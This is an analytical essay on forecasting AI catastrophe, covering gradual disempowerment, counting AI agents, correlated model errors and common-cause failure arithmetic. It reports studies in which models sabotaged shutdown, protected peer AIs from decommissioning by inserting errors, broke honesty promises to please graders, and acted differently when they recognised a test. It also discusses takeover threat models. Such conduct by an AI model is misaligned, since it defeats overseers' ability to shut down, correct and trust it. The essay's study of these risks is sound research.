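*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, which are abrupt, large-scale events, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals control networks of hacked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source riot, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

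This scenario fails stage 4, because people do much of the harm and no AI system has to seek power. It would also fail stage 5, because the AI systems don't end up in control.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, however, the number of separate disruptions matters more than the number of AI agents. Even if one company's model ran the power grid, the trading floor and the news feed, the disruptions would still make each other worse. A decomposition that allows for any number of agents could still leave out this interaction between disruptions.

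Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, as an existential catastrophe has to be, because economies recovered from the pandemic.

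Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction against the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. In their model, humanity is safe if AI reaches a technical plateau. She argues that AI that never becomes extremely powerful could still weaken society if enough institutions came to depend on it. She compares this to a financial crisis, which doesn't require one bank powerful enough to manipulate the world economy. Banks gradually hold less cash, and because they can borrow from each other, nothing goes visibly wrong until a shock hits them all. She also doubts that a serious accident would prompt a ban on AI in time, because people have no accident to react to when the system absorbs every small failure.

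Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model covers thousands of years and can include slow catastrophes. If fairly weak AI drove humanity extinct over several centuries, it would have been powerful enough to do so, so by their definition there would have been no technical plateau. They add that they set out to list the ways humanity could survive AI, not every way it could fail to. For example, the United States and China could fight a nuclear war over the race to build AI before anyone had built powerful systems.

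The definition keeps the model consistent, but it makes the probability of a plateau much harder to estimate. The moderate optimist gave each of the four stories a 50 percent chance and got a risk of 6.25 percent. Suppose this forecaster considered only whether the science would stall, and believes that accumulated damage would still have a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity if it did. That adds 10 percentage points, for a total of about 16 percent. Under the stricter definition, the chance of a plateau falls from 50 to 40 percent. Changing that figure alone raises the risk to only 7.5 percent, because the chances for the other three stories also have to fall. Dung described the survival-stories total as an upper bound on the risk, but Vredenburgh's objection shows how it could be too low.

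### Disempowerment without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because of deliberate actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

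AI would weaken both. Companies that insist on human oversight lose to companies that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes replacing them more attractive. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Voters could try to protect their position through the state, but companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

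Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Either outcome could fail to meet the condition in Carlsmith's stage 4, because the systems may only be doing the jobs people gave them. Relative disempowerment could also count as survival under the survival-stories model, since people might keep their private autonomy.

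Christiano's objection to Critch applies here too. If every AI system faithfully serves its owner, wealth that flows to AI systems still belongs to their owners. The result might be rule by a few very rich people, which would be terrible for everyone else but is a different catastrophe from the loss of all human control. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labour would be too fast, large and complex for owners to oversee. That is plausible, but it again raises the question of whether the systems would do what their owners wanted when nobody was checking.

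Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described because they leave out opposition. In his view, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse, although societies also reflect on new technologies, organise against them and change course. This is somewhat unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain at length why resistance might fail, though that doesn't show that it probably would. Jedlička doesn't conclude that people are safe, because he expects that merely anticipating very powerful AI could cause major social conflict. That would be another route that a decomposition about misaligned agents leaves out.

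### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures among AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways people don't want. The report also lists seven risk factors, including selection pressures, information asymmetries and network effects.

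Collusion to gain power fits stages 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's decomposition, which count the power of all the systems together. But miscoordination and conflict can kill people without any system seeking power, and such cases do not meet the condition in stage 4. So a forecaster who wants to add multi-agent risks to Carlsmith's total should leave out most collusion, because the total already includes it.

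In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) show that some of these problems don't depend on rivalry between owners. They consider agents that a single organisation controls, such as a personnel agent that interacts with the agents for computer access and payroll, and conclude that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One agent's mistake can spread to the others. Agents can persuade each other into a false consensus, or produce a bad result together even though each pursues a sensible goal. Agents built on similar models can also all fail on the same input.

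Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to assess how severe these failures are. A payroll error is far less severe than human extinction, so their work supports the mechanism but provides little evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

### What would show that these routes add to the risk

The routes add to a decomposition's total only if they lead to catastrophe in worlds that the decomposition counts as safe:

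P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe through the stages) + P(some stage fails) × P(catastrophe | some stage fails)

Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a 38 percent chance that stages 1 and 2 come true but stage 3 or 4 fails. In these worlds, people can build APS systems and have strong reasons to, but misaligned power-seeking never does a trillion dollars of damage. If one in ten of these worlds ended in catastrophe anyway (an invented figure), the total probability of catastrophe would rise from 5.1 to about 9 percent.

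Whether one in ten is reasonable depends largely on what would happen if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

| Route | Where Carlsmith's decomposition leaves it out | If every system did what its owner wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable targets | Perhaps stage 4 | Mostly prevented |
| Influence-seeking systems | Nowhere | Prevented |
| Production Web | Perhaps stage 4 | Disputed between Christiano and Critch |
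| Flash war | Stage 4, perhaps stage 2 | Still possible through error |
| Accumulated damage | Stage 4 | Still possible, since people do much of the harm |
| Gradual disempowerment | Stage 4 | Possible, though some owners might keep control |

To test the disputed cases, researchers could give several agents different owners, check that each agent serves its owner faithfully when it works alone, and then let them compete. If the agents regularly produced a result that every owner rejected, Critch's claim would gain support. The researchers would also need to run the test with human representatives, because Christiano thinks well-aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people do. If both groups did equally badly, the failure would be an old problem rather than a new risk from AI. Removing one agent partway through would show whether the process is robust or depends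 on that agent.

Evidence about gradual disempowerment has to come from whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US output stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Their argument implies that this share will fall as AI replaces workers. But a fall could have other causes, and the argument also depends on people losing political influence as their work becomes less valuable. A rough test would compare governments that depend on oil revenue with those that depend on taxing their citizens' work.

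## Whether many AI systems behave as one

For most forecasting purposes, a thousand AI systems are close to a single agent if they fail together and act together, but not if they fail separately and compete. The four views on whether the number of agents matters differ largely because they rest on different expectations about how much AI systems will fail together and cooperate. Counting the systems doesn't settle that, and the count itself depends on what someone means by one agent.

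### Counting one deployment several ways

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional household in 2030 whose owner lets an AI agent called Claude 6.1-Agent fix the slow internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and sends a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents to look at nearby networks, while the household's Alexa coordinates the work. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. An AI that identified itself as a particular build of Claude approved the route, but nobody can trace that AI, and the Qwen agents no longer exist. The story raises the question of how many AI actors were involved.

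That one house has eighteen Claudes. Suppose 100,000 households accept the same offer on the same morning, while the developer is halfway through an update, so half the households get new weights, or parameters. These figures are invented, and the table counts only the Claudes.

| What counts as one agent | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| The developer's whole fleet | 1 |
| A set of weights | 2 |
| A team of copies working for one household | 100,000 |
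| A household and its AI together | 100,000 |
| A running copy | 1.8 million |
| A stretch of work in one persona, if each copy changes persona once | 3.6 million |

The last row comes from a debate among philosophers. A language model can drift out of its usual assistant character and into another during a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes seriously the idea that each stretch of conversation in one character is a separate mind. It also considers the rival idea that all the stretches in which a given model shows the same character belong to one mind, which would give far fewer minds.

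Someone could also draw the boundary around more than one company's AIs. *The Pando Problem*, an essay named after a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees with a single root system, suggests that it may sometimes be useful to think of all the leading AIs as one loosely coordinated organism. Companies train them in similar ways, and the same attacks work on many of them.

A forecaster who gives each agent its own chance of going wrong has to choose between these counts, because the total risk could depend heavily on whether there are two agents or 1.8 million. Most Claude users never face this choice. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that an average user can feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour without distinguishing a model from a running copy or a conversation.

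### Grouping by goals

Arbel and colleagues recommend grouping AI systems by their goals so that the law can deter them. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If each cares only about herself, punishing Anna for something Betty did won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither, so the law has to treat the pair as one agent. The same grouping makes sense in a forecast, because people will find it much harder to play two AI systems off against each other if each is content for the other to win.

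In a footnote to *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith roughly treats AI instances as one agent if they work towards the same outcome in the world and belong to the same lineage. Copies of the same weights can qualify, as can updated versions that keep the old goals and new systems that the old ones trained to share them. Systems from different companies that happen to share a goal don't qualify, just as two friends with the same altruistic values are still two people. An altruist's clones would count as the same agent as the altruist, but copies that each care about what happens to themselves in particular, such as a selfish person's clones, would not.

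Under Carlsmith's definition, the example has one agent if every copy of Claude wants faster internet for all the households, and 1.8 million if each copy cares only about completing its own task. The right number depends on goals that researchers can't yet reliably identify.

There is a little evidence on whether models care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself", but the change made no difference to the other models. Models that already resisted did so more often when they read that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. They may be right, but a model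 with no interest in its copies might also resist more often because it read that it would never run again.

People can also supply part of an agent. A human could provide two of the three properties of an APS system, the planning and the understanding of power. For example, an intelligence agency might have an AI system that is extremely good at hacking and persuasion but has no plans of its own. Officers could choose the targets and decide when to act and when to hide, until the agency had more power than anyone could take back. The agency and its AI would together have all three properties, even though the AI alone would not be an APS system.

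Counting the operators and their AI systems as one agent would bring the case under Carlsmith's definition, but it wouldn't add to his risk estimate, because the operators intended the power-seeking. The case also differs from an autonomous system in scale, because a person can direct only a limited number of AI systems at once.

### Whether a coordinated group is unipolar

People who agree about how many AI systems there are can still disagree about whether the world is unipolar. Some call a world multipolar if it contains several powerful agents whose values differ more than trivially. Others care about the distinction because agents might fight, so they call a world unipolar if serious conflict between its AI systems is impossible. Suppose five AI systems from five companies have somewhat different values but always settle their disputes by negotiation. That world is multipolar by the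 first definition and unipolar by the second.

Small differences in training data might be enough to give AI systems different values, since humans are nearly identical genetically and still disagree about a great deal. But defining polarity by values gives odd results when applied to countries or individuals. Most discussions of foreign policy treat the United States as one actor, although its roughly 330 million people have different values, and even one person can have conflicting wishes. Five AI systems under a binding agreement might likewise count as one actor, even if their values differ.

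Neither definition quite captures what people would need to be safe. Humans could hope to bargain with rival AI systems, or join a coalition of them, only if the systems disagreed so much that some would rather side with humans than with each other. AI systems could have different values, and even fight occasionally, without ever preferring humans as allies.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

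Researchers can measure fairly well whether models give the same wrong answers, which is one kind of similarity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

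Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, though, because multiple-choice tests usually include wrong answers that look right. Two people who had never met would probably also agree more often than chance when both were wrong. Giving the same questions to people would help show how much of the agreement comes from the models and how much from the test.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the gap is very large.

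In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was wrong on 15.7 percent of the questions. The best single model was wrong on 9.5 percent, so all fifteen were wrong together on at most that share. If fifteen models were each right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong on only about 0.4 percent of questions.

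The vote failed on almost 16 percent of the questions, but all fifteen models failed together on only 1.6 percent. If misalignment followed a similar pattern, a forecaster who took "AI will be misaligned" to mean that enough systems will be misaligned would need to give it a much higher probability than one who took it to mean that all systems will be.

Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models, drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families, judge the same claims. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average correlation between their errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But both models in a pair accepted the same false claim almost as often across families (8.9 percent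 of the time) as within them (9.8 percent). With a second method, pairs from different families did so slightly more often than pairs from the same family.

This is because the overlap depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, so a partner that is more different but makes more mistakes may be no improvement. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

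The evidence on current commercial models is more limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Claude on 46 hard questions and reports that both confidently gave the same wrong answer to twelve of them. Twelve cases are too few to rule out chance.

All of these studies concern knowledge and judgement. A model that misremembers Colombian law isn't pursuing the wrong objective, and two models could make all the same factual errors but have different goals. The results do suggest that separate companies are building similar systems, which makes similar misbehaviour more likely, but the results don't show by how much.

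### Whether training gives models the same bad habits

A more direct common cause could be reinforcement learning, which the leading developers use on a growing scale. A grader, often automated, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, even if its developers want something else.

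Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave the copies a coding task in which a model could break an explicit promise to be honest in order to finish.

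The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the effect of changing what the documents said about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents. The documents about finishing therefore hadn't made it more dishonest, but it broke its promise far less often after seeing the ones that said honesty was rewarded.

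This result comes from one model by one developer. Højmark and colleagues list signs of similar behaviour elsewhere, including early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their work to it. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't replicate the result. A single attempt during a training course doesn't refute the original finding, but it is a reason not to assume every developer's models will learn the same habit.

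Some recent research aims to explain which traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A trait can spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, in which a trait became more common merely because it tended to accompany well-rewarded actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany badly rewarded ones.

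Reward-seeking, in which a model tries to please its grader, could be especially likely to spread because it works in almost any training environment. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If that holds for real models, companies that broaden their training will all be making their models more likely to seek reward.

But the same training method can produce different results. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), whether a misbehaviour grows during reinforcement learning depends on how common it was beforehand and how much the reward function favours it. Measurements of both, taken before training began, correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Two companies could therefore use the same method on different starting models, or with different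 rewards, and end up with models that have opposite habits.

So it would be a mistake to treat failures at different developers as independent, but this research gives no figure for how closely they are linked. The next section's formula for correlated failure requires that figure, so forecasters have to guess it for now.

AI systems could also share a habit without sharing a goal. Two reward-seeking models from rival companies would seek reward from different graders. They might fail in the same way, even at the same time, without any reason to help each other.

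### Whether AI systems protect each other

AI agents already cooperate on tasks that people give them. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents. A takeover forecast depends more on whether AI systems will cooperate when nobody has asked them to.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports tests of eight models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, in situations where doing their job would harm another AI. In one test, which Toback (2026) describes in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, and doing so would have shut down a peer AI. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting the peer. The models learned about their relationship with it only from documents they came across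 during the task.

All eight models sometimes protected the peer anyway, for instance by deliberately putting errors in their work or interfering with the shutdown. In some conditions they did so up to 99 percent of the time. They were more protective of peers that had cooperated with them, but also protected some they recognised as uncooperative. They resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present.

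The researchers don't know why. In a second article, Fortune (2026) reports their suggestions: the models may be imitating human loyalty, they may be averse to harming other agents, or there may be "something resembling AI solidarity". An aversion to harming agents should protect humans too, so it might make a takeover less likely, whereas solidarity among AI systems would make one more likely. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by making a model choose between protecting another AI and protecting a person.

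Models in ordinary use probably wouldn't behave this way so often. The 99 percent figure is a maximum, not an average. OpenBrain is also the name of the leading company in *AI 2027*, so a model trained on that scenario might be continuing its plot. *The Pando Problem* warns that what language models do in artificial-sounding ethical dilemmas isn't necessarily very informative. Højmark and colleagues found that some models identified a set-up as a test and chose their answer to look good. Protecting a peer from deletion is also very different from planning a takeover with it.

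A useful next experiment would compare how models treat copies of themselves and models from other companies, given the same history of cooperation with each. If models protected only their own copies, a world with several developers would have some of the rivalry that the more hopeful views rely on. If they protected all AI systems equally, having more developers would help much less.

AI systems might also coordinate without communicating. *The Pando Problem* argues that a system that expects similar systems to act in a certain way may take this as evidence of how it will act itself, and all of them may then do the same thing. The essay compares competition between closely linked agents to a sword-fight between your own two hands, each holding a toothpick. A real fight is difficult because you know too much about what each hand will do.

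But two hands share a brain at every moment, while copies of a model can be in separate conversations and see different things. Models from rival companies have even less in common. A system that needed others to join its attempt to take power, and would lose everything if they didn't, would have to predict their behaviour very reliably. Evidence that models give the same answers to quiz questions doesn't come close to showing that it could.

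### Telling one agent from many that act as one

Developers can count their sets of weights and running copies, and researchers can measure how often models make the same errors. Goals are much harder to observe. Arbel and colleagues point out that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. For example, seventeen copies of Claude that split up the job of testing a network might look like seventeen agents because each tests a different part.

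Systems that share weights can also act differently in the same situation. When the early version of o3 believed that the grader rewarded finishing, it broke its promise in 40 percent of runs and kept it in the rest.

The clearest evidence would come from cases where the group's interests conflict with a member's. If a copy gives up its own task, or accepts being shut down, so that another copy can succeed, the two are behaving like one agent. If it cooperates only while it benefits, they are more like business partners. Routine teamwork fits both possibilities, because each copy's work helps the others anyway.

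Arbel and colleagues propose a legal arrangement that might reveal the boundaries between AI agents. An "A-corp" would be a company that humans own and AI systems run, with its own money and computing power. An AI manager that gave control to a system with different goals could lose those resources, so it would have a strong reason to share control only with systems it trusted. A-corps whose managers chose badly would tend to go out of business. Over time, each surviving A-corp should act as a single agent with fairly consistent goals. For this to work, AI managers would have to judge each other's goals better than human researchers can now. People would also get the evidence only after giving AI systems control of a good deal of property.

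For now, a forecaster can treat copies of one model as sharing a source of failure, since they all have the same flaws in their weights. Models from different developers also share many errors, and perhaps some undesirable behaviours, but we don't know how strongly they are correlated in the kinds of misbehaviour that could lead to catastrophe. It is even less certain whether either group would act as one to gain power, because most of the evidence comes from staged experiments with no real stakes.

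## How the arithmetic changes when stages are reworded for many agents

Suppose five AI systems each have a 10 percent chance of seeking power in misaligned ways (both figures are illustrative). A forecaster who believes this should give 10 percent to a stage about one particular system. If each system's behavior is independent of the others', the forecaster should give 41 percent to a stage about "at least one" system, 0.9 percent to a stage about "most" of them, and 0.001 percent to a stage about "all" of them.

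The chance that none of the five fails is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, which leaves 41 percent for at least one failure. For any other threshold, the forecaster adds up the chances of each number of failures. With n systems that each fail with probability p, the chance of k or more independent failures is

B(k) = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j systems out of n.

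### Adding a common cause

Systems that different companies trained by similar methods probably don't fail independently. The simplest way to allow for this is to imagine two kinds of world. With probability c, a single draw decides the matter for every system, so either all of them fail or none do. Otherwise each system gets its own draw. Then

P(at least k fail) = c × p + (1 − c) × B(k)

If c is one half, the chance of at least one failure is half of 10 percent plus half of 41 percent, or about 25 percent. The table shows this chance for four illustrative values of c.

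| Common cause, c | At least one fails | Three or more fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 0.05 | 39% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row the number of systems no longer matters, because any number of them would fail exactly as one would. Even a little sharing changes some of the answers, since raising c from zero to 0.05 hardly affects the chance of at least one failure but makes the failure of all five about 500 times as likely.

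*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses the same two-case model for groups of AI agents, where c is the correlation between any two agents' results. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, apply the formula to language models that vote on an answer. As they add voters, the chance of a wrong majority falls and levels off at c × p. In the example with c at one half, a majority of a million systems would still fail 5 percent of the time, while the chance of at least one failure would rise to 55 percent. Adding systems therefore widens the gap between the at-least-one reading and the other two.

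### How engineers treat shared failures

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A k-out-of-n system works as long as at least k of its n components work. For example, a 1-out-of-3 set of pressure sensors protects a plant until all three fail, while a 2-out-of-3 set protects it only until two fail. A forecaster who thinks one well-behaved AI system could protect humanity is describing a 1-out-of-n system, and one who thinks a single failure would be fatal is describing an n-out-of-n system.

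*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of reliability lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, works through an example with three components tested once a year. Each component fails by itself five times per million hours on average. Shared shocks arrive ten times per million hours, and each has a 20 percent chance of disabling any given component. A system that needs only one of the three components to work (1-out-of-3) would fail to respond about 0.04 percent of the time. A system that needs two (2-out-of-3) would fail to respond about 0.65 percent of the time, or 17 times as often. Shared shocks account for about 94 percent of the first figure and 70 percent of the second.

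They divide a shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which is the common feature that exposes all the components to it. Their examples of coupling factors include shared design, software, procedures, staff and location. Rival AI companies have different staff and buildings but similar designs and training procedures. If a flawed method of scoring answers taught every company's models to seek power, the flaw would be the root cause and the companies' shared use of the method would be the coupling factor. Reid and colleagues call shared weaknesses in similar models "monoculture collapse".

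Fixing a root cause lowers p, which reduces the risk on all three readings. Removing a coupling factor lowers c. In the table, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the chance that all five systems fail from 5 to 0.5 percent, but raises the chance that at least one does from 25 to 39 percent. So greater variety among AI systems improves safety only if people can survive some failures.

Engineers usually quantify shared failure with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta, like c in the formula above, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. A checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives beta values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Another checklist, by Humphreys, goes up to 30 percent for equipment that scores worst on every factor. These values come largely from expert judgement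 and apply to equipment that engineers often separate on purpose. Nobody has an equivalent checklist for AI misalignment, and the measured correlations between models mostly concern wrong answers to test questions. A forecaster who sets c as low as 0.05 is assuming that AI systems are about as separate as well-designed safety equipment, which seems optimistic.

### What a single correlation figure leaves out

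In the beta-factor model, a common cause disables every component. Rausand and Lundteigen note that often only some of them fail, so the model can be too pessimistic. The binomial failure rate model instead gives each component its own chance of surviving a shock.

The difference is large even for five systems. Suppose a shock, such as a war or a widely copied change in training, has an 18 percent chance of happening. If it happens, each system has a 55 percent chance of failing, and otherwise none fails. Each system's overall risk is still 10 percent, and the correlation between any two is still 0.5.

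| Common cause | At least one fails | Three or more fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, half the time | 25% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| A shock that each system may survive | 18% | 10.8% | 0.9% |

The chance of a majority failing doubles, and the chance of all five failing falls by more than 80%. The risk of each system and the correlation between every pair are not enough to determine which row to use.

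In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the members of a group fail together. Chen also tested 67 language models on a set of maths problems. All the models failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The measured rate is based on only 17 such problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent, but that whole range is above the prediction. If misalignment resembled maths errors in this respect, forecasters who relied on pairwise correlations would underestimate the chance that every system fails.

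When systems have different levels of risk, the chance that they all fail can't exceed the risk of the safest one. Suppose four systems each have a 12 percent risk and the fifth has a 2 percent risk, so the average is still 10 percent. The chance that all five fail is then at most 2 percent, and the chance that at least one fails is at least 12 percent, however much they have in common. The three readings give the same number only when the systems always fail together, which requires them to have equal risks.

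A shared failure can also come from outside the AI systems. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models three AI agents whose answers go to a voting program, and points out that adding agents can't make the whole more reliable than the voting program. People who relied on several AI systems to check each other might likewise depend on one monitoring service to tell them which system to trust. If that service had a 2 percent chance of failing at a critical moment, and its failure were as bad as losing a majority of the systems, the 0.9 percent risk in the independent case would rise to about 2.8 percent.

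The formula also assumes that one failure has no effect on the next, but it could make the next more or less likely. If people responded to the first serious incident by shutting down every similar system, there might be a 41 percent chance of one failure and almost no chance of five. Carlsmith cites possible responses to early warnings as one reason to doubt stage 4. One system's attempt to gain power could also prompt others. Engineers call this a cascading failure and usually model it separately from common causes.

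### Working back from Carlsmith's 65 percent

A forecaster usually gives one probability for a stage and says nothing about each system or how closely the systems are linked. Carlsmith's 65 percent for stage 4, for example, covers any number of systems that collectively do a trillion dollars of damage. Suppose, for simplicity, that one failure is enough to do that much. If the systems are independent, the chance that each one fails is then

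p = 1 − (1 − 0.65)^(1/n)

The table gives this figure for five systems and for a hundred, along with what the common-cause formula implies.

| How the systems fail | Each system's risk, with five systems | Each system's risk, with a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 19% | 1% |
| Half the time together | 39% | 30% |
| Always together | 65% | 65% |

Two people could agree on a 65 percent chance that at least one system fails, even if one thought a typical system was 99 percent likely to behave and the other thought it would probably fail. With five systems, that 65 percent would imply a 5 percent chance that most of them fail if the failures were independent, and a 65 percent chance if the systems always failed together. Two forecasters who made these different assumptions would disagree about whether people could find enough trustworthy AI systems to help them recover, but their figures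 for stage 4 would be the same.

Setting c to one half also gives similar answers for five systems (39 percent) and a hundred (30 percent). The number of systems changes the answer most for people who think the systems' failures are unrelated.

Carlsmith's reasons for 65 percent suggest something in between. He expects developers to differ in caution, which would make their systems fail separately, but the world's response to earlier warnings would affect all the systems at once. He has already included another common cause, the difficulty of alignment, in his 40 percent for stage 3, so a forecaster who also used it to justify a high c at stage 4 would count it twice.

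### From failed systems to disempowered humans

The next stage asks whether the failures are enough to disempower humanity, and the answer depends on how many systems have failed. The two stages can go into one sum. If s(k) is the chance that k failing systems are enough, then

P(disempowerment) = sum, for k from 1 to n, of P(exactly k fail) × s(k)

The critical-mass test with ten systems was a sum of the same kind, except that it counted aligned systems instead of failed ones.

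In the simplest cases, s(k) jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, so the risks of disempowerment are already in the first table. If one failure is enough, the risk from five independent systems is 41 percent. If a majority must fail, the risk is 0.9 percent, and if all five must fail, it is 0.001 percent. With c at one half, these risks become 25, 5.4 and 5.0 percent.

Dividing these results by the chance of at least one failure gives the probability that the forecaster should assign to stage 5. If disempowerment requires a majority of the systems to fail, this probability is 2 percent when they fail independently, 21 percent when c is one half, and 100 percent when they always fail together. To estimate stage 5, a forecaster therefore has to consider how many systems are likely to have failed once stage 4 has come true, as well as how well humans would fight back.

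Most forecasters won't know which threshold applies. One might give a 20 percent chance that a single failure is enough, 50 percent that it takes a majority, and 30 percent that it takes all five (again, illustrative figures). The total risk is then 8.6 percent if the systems are independent, 9.3 percent with c at one half, and 10 percent if they always fail together. These totals are close because a common cause lowers the risk where one failure would be enough and raises it in the other two cases, and for this forecaster the two effects nearly cancel out.

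Five independent systems are more dangerous than five that always fail together if the chance that one failure is enough exceeds about 23 or 24 percent, and safer if it is lower. For someone with these beliefs about p, the question most worth researching may be whether one rogue system could win, because the answer also determines whether links between the systems raise or lower the risk.

The function s(k) leaves out differences in power between systems and the reasons they failed. Five systems that went wrong because of the same training might cooperate more easily than five that went wrong for unrelated reasons, so the same number of failures could be more dangerous when they have a common cause.

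A forecaster can also avoid the count by estimating the result directly. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a shorter version of his argument. One of its stages is that misaligned systems "will disempower humans at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", and he puts this at 20 percent. In the longer version, the probabilities for stages 4 to 6 multiply to about 25 percent. The figures needn't match, because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems. The direct estimate is less sensitive to wording, but it doesn't show how many failures the forecaster has in mind.

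### Hidden conditioning

Singular wording can also add a condition that nobody wrote down. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance to a unipolar world, and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent in a unipolar world and 10 percent in a multipolar one. The total risk is

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

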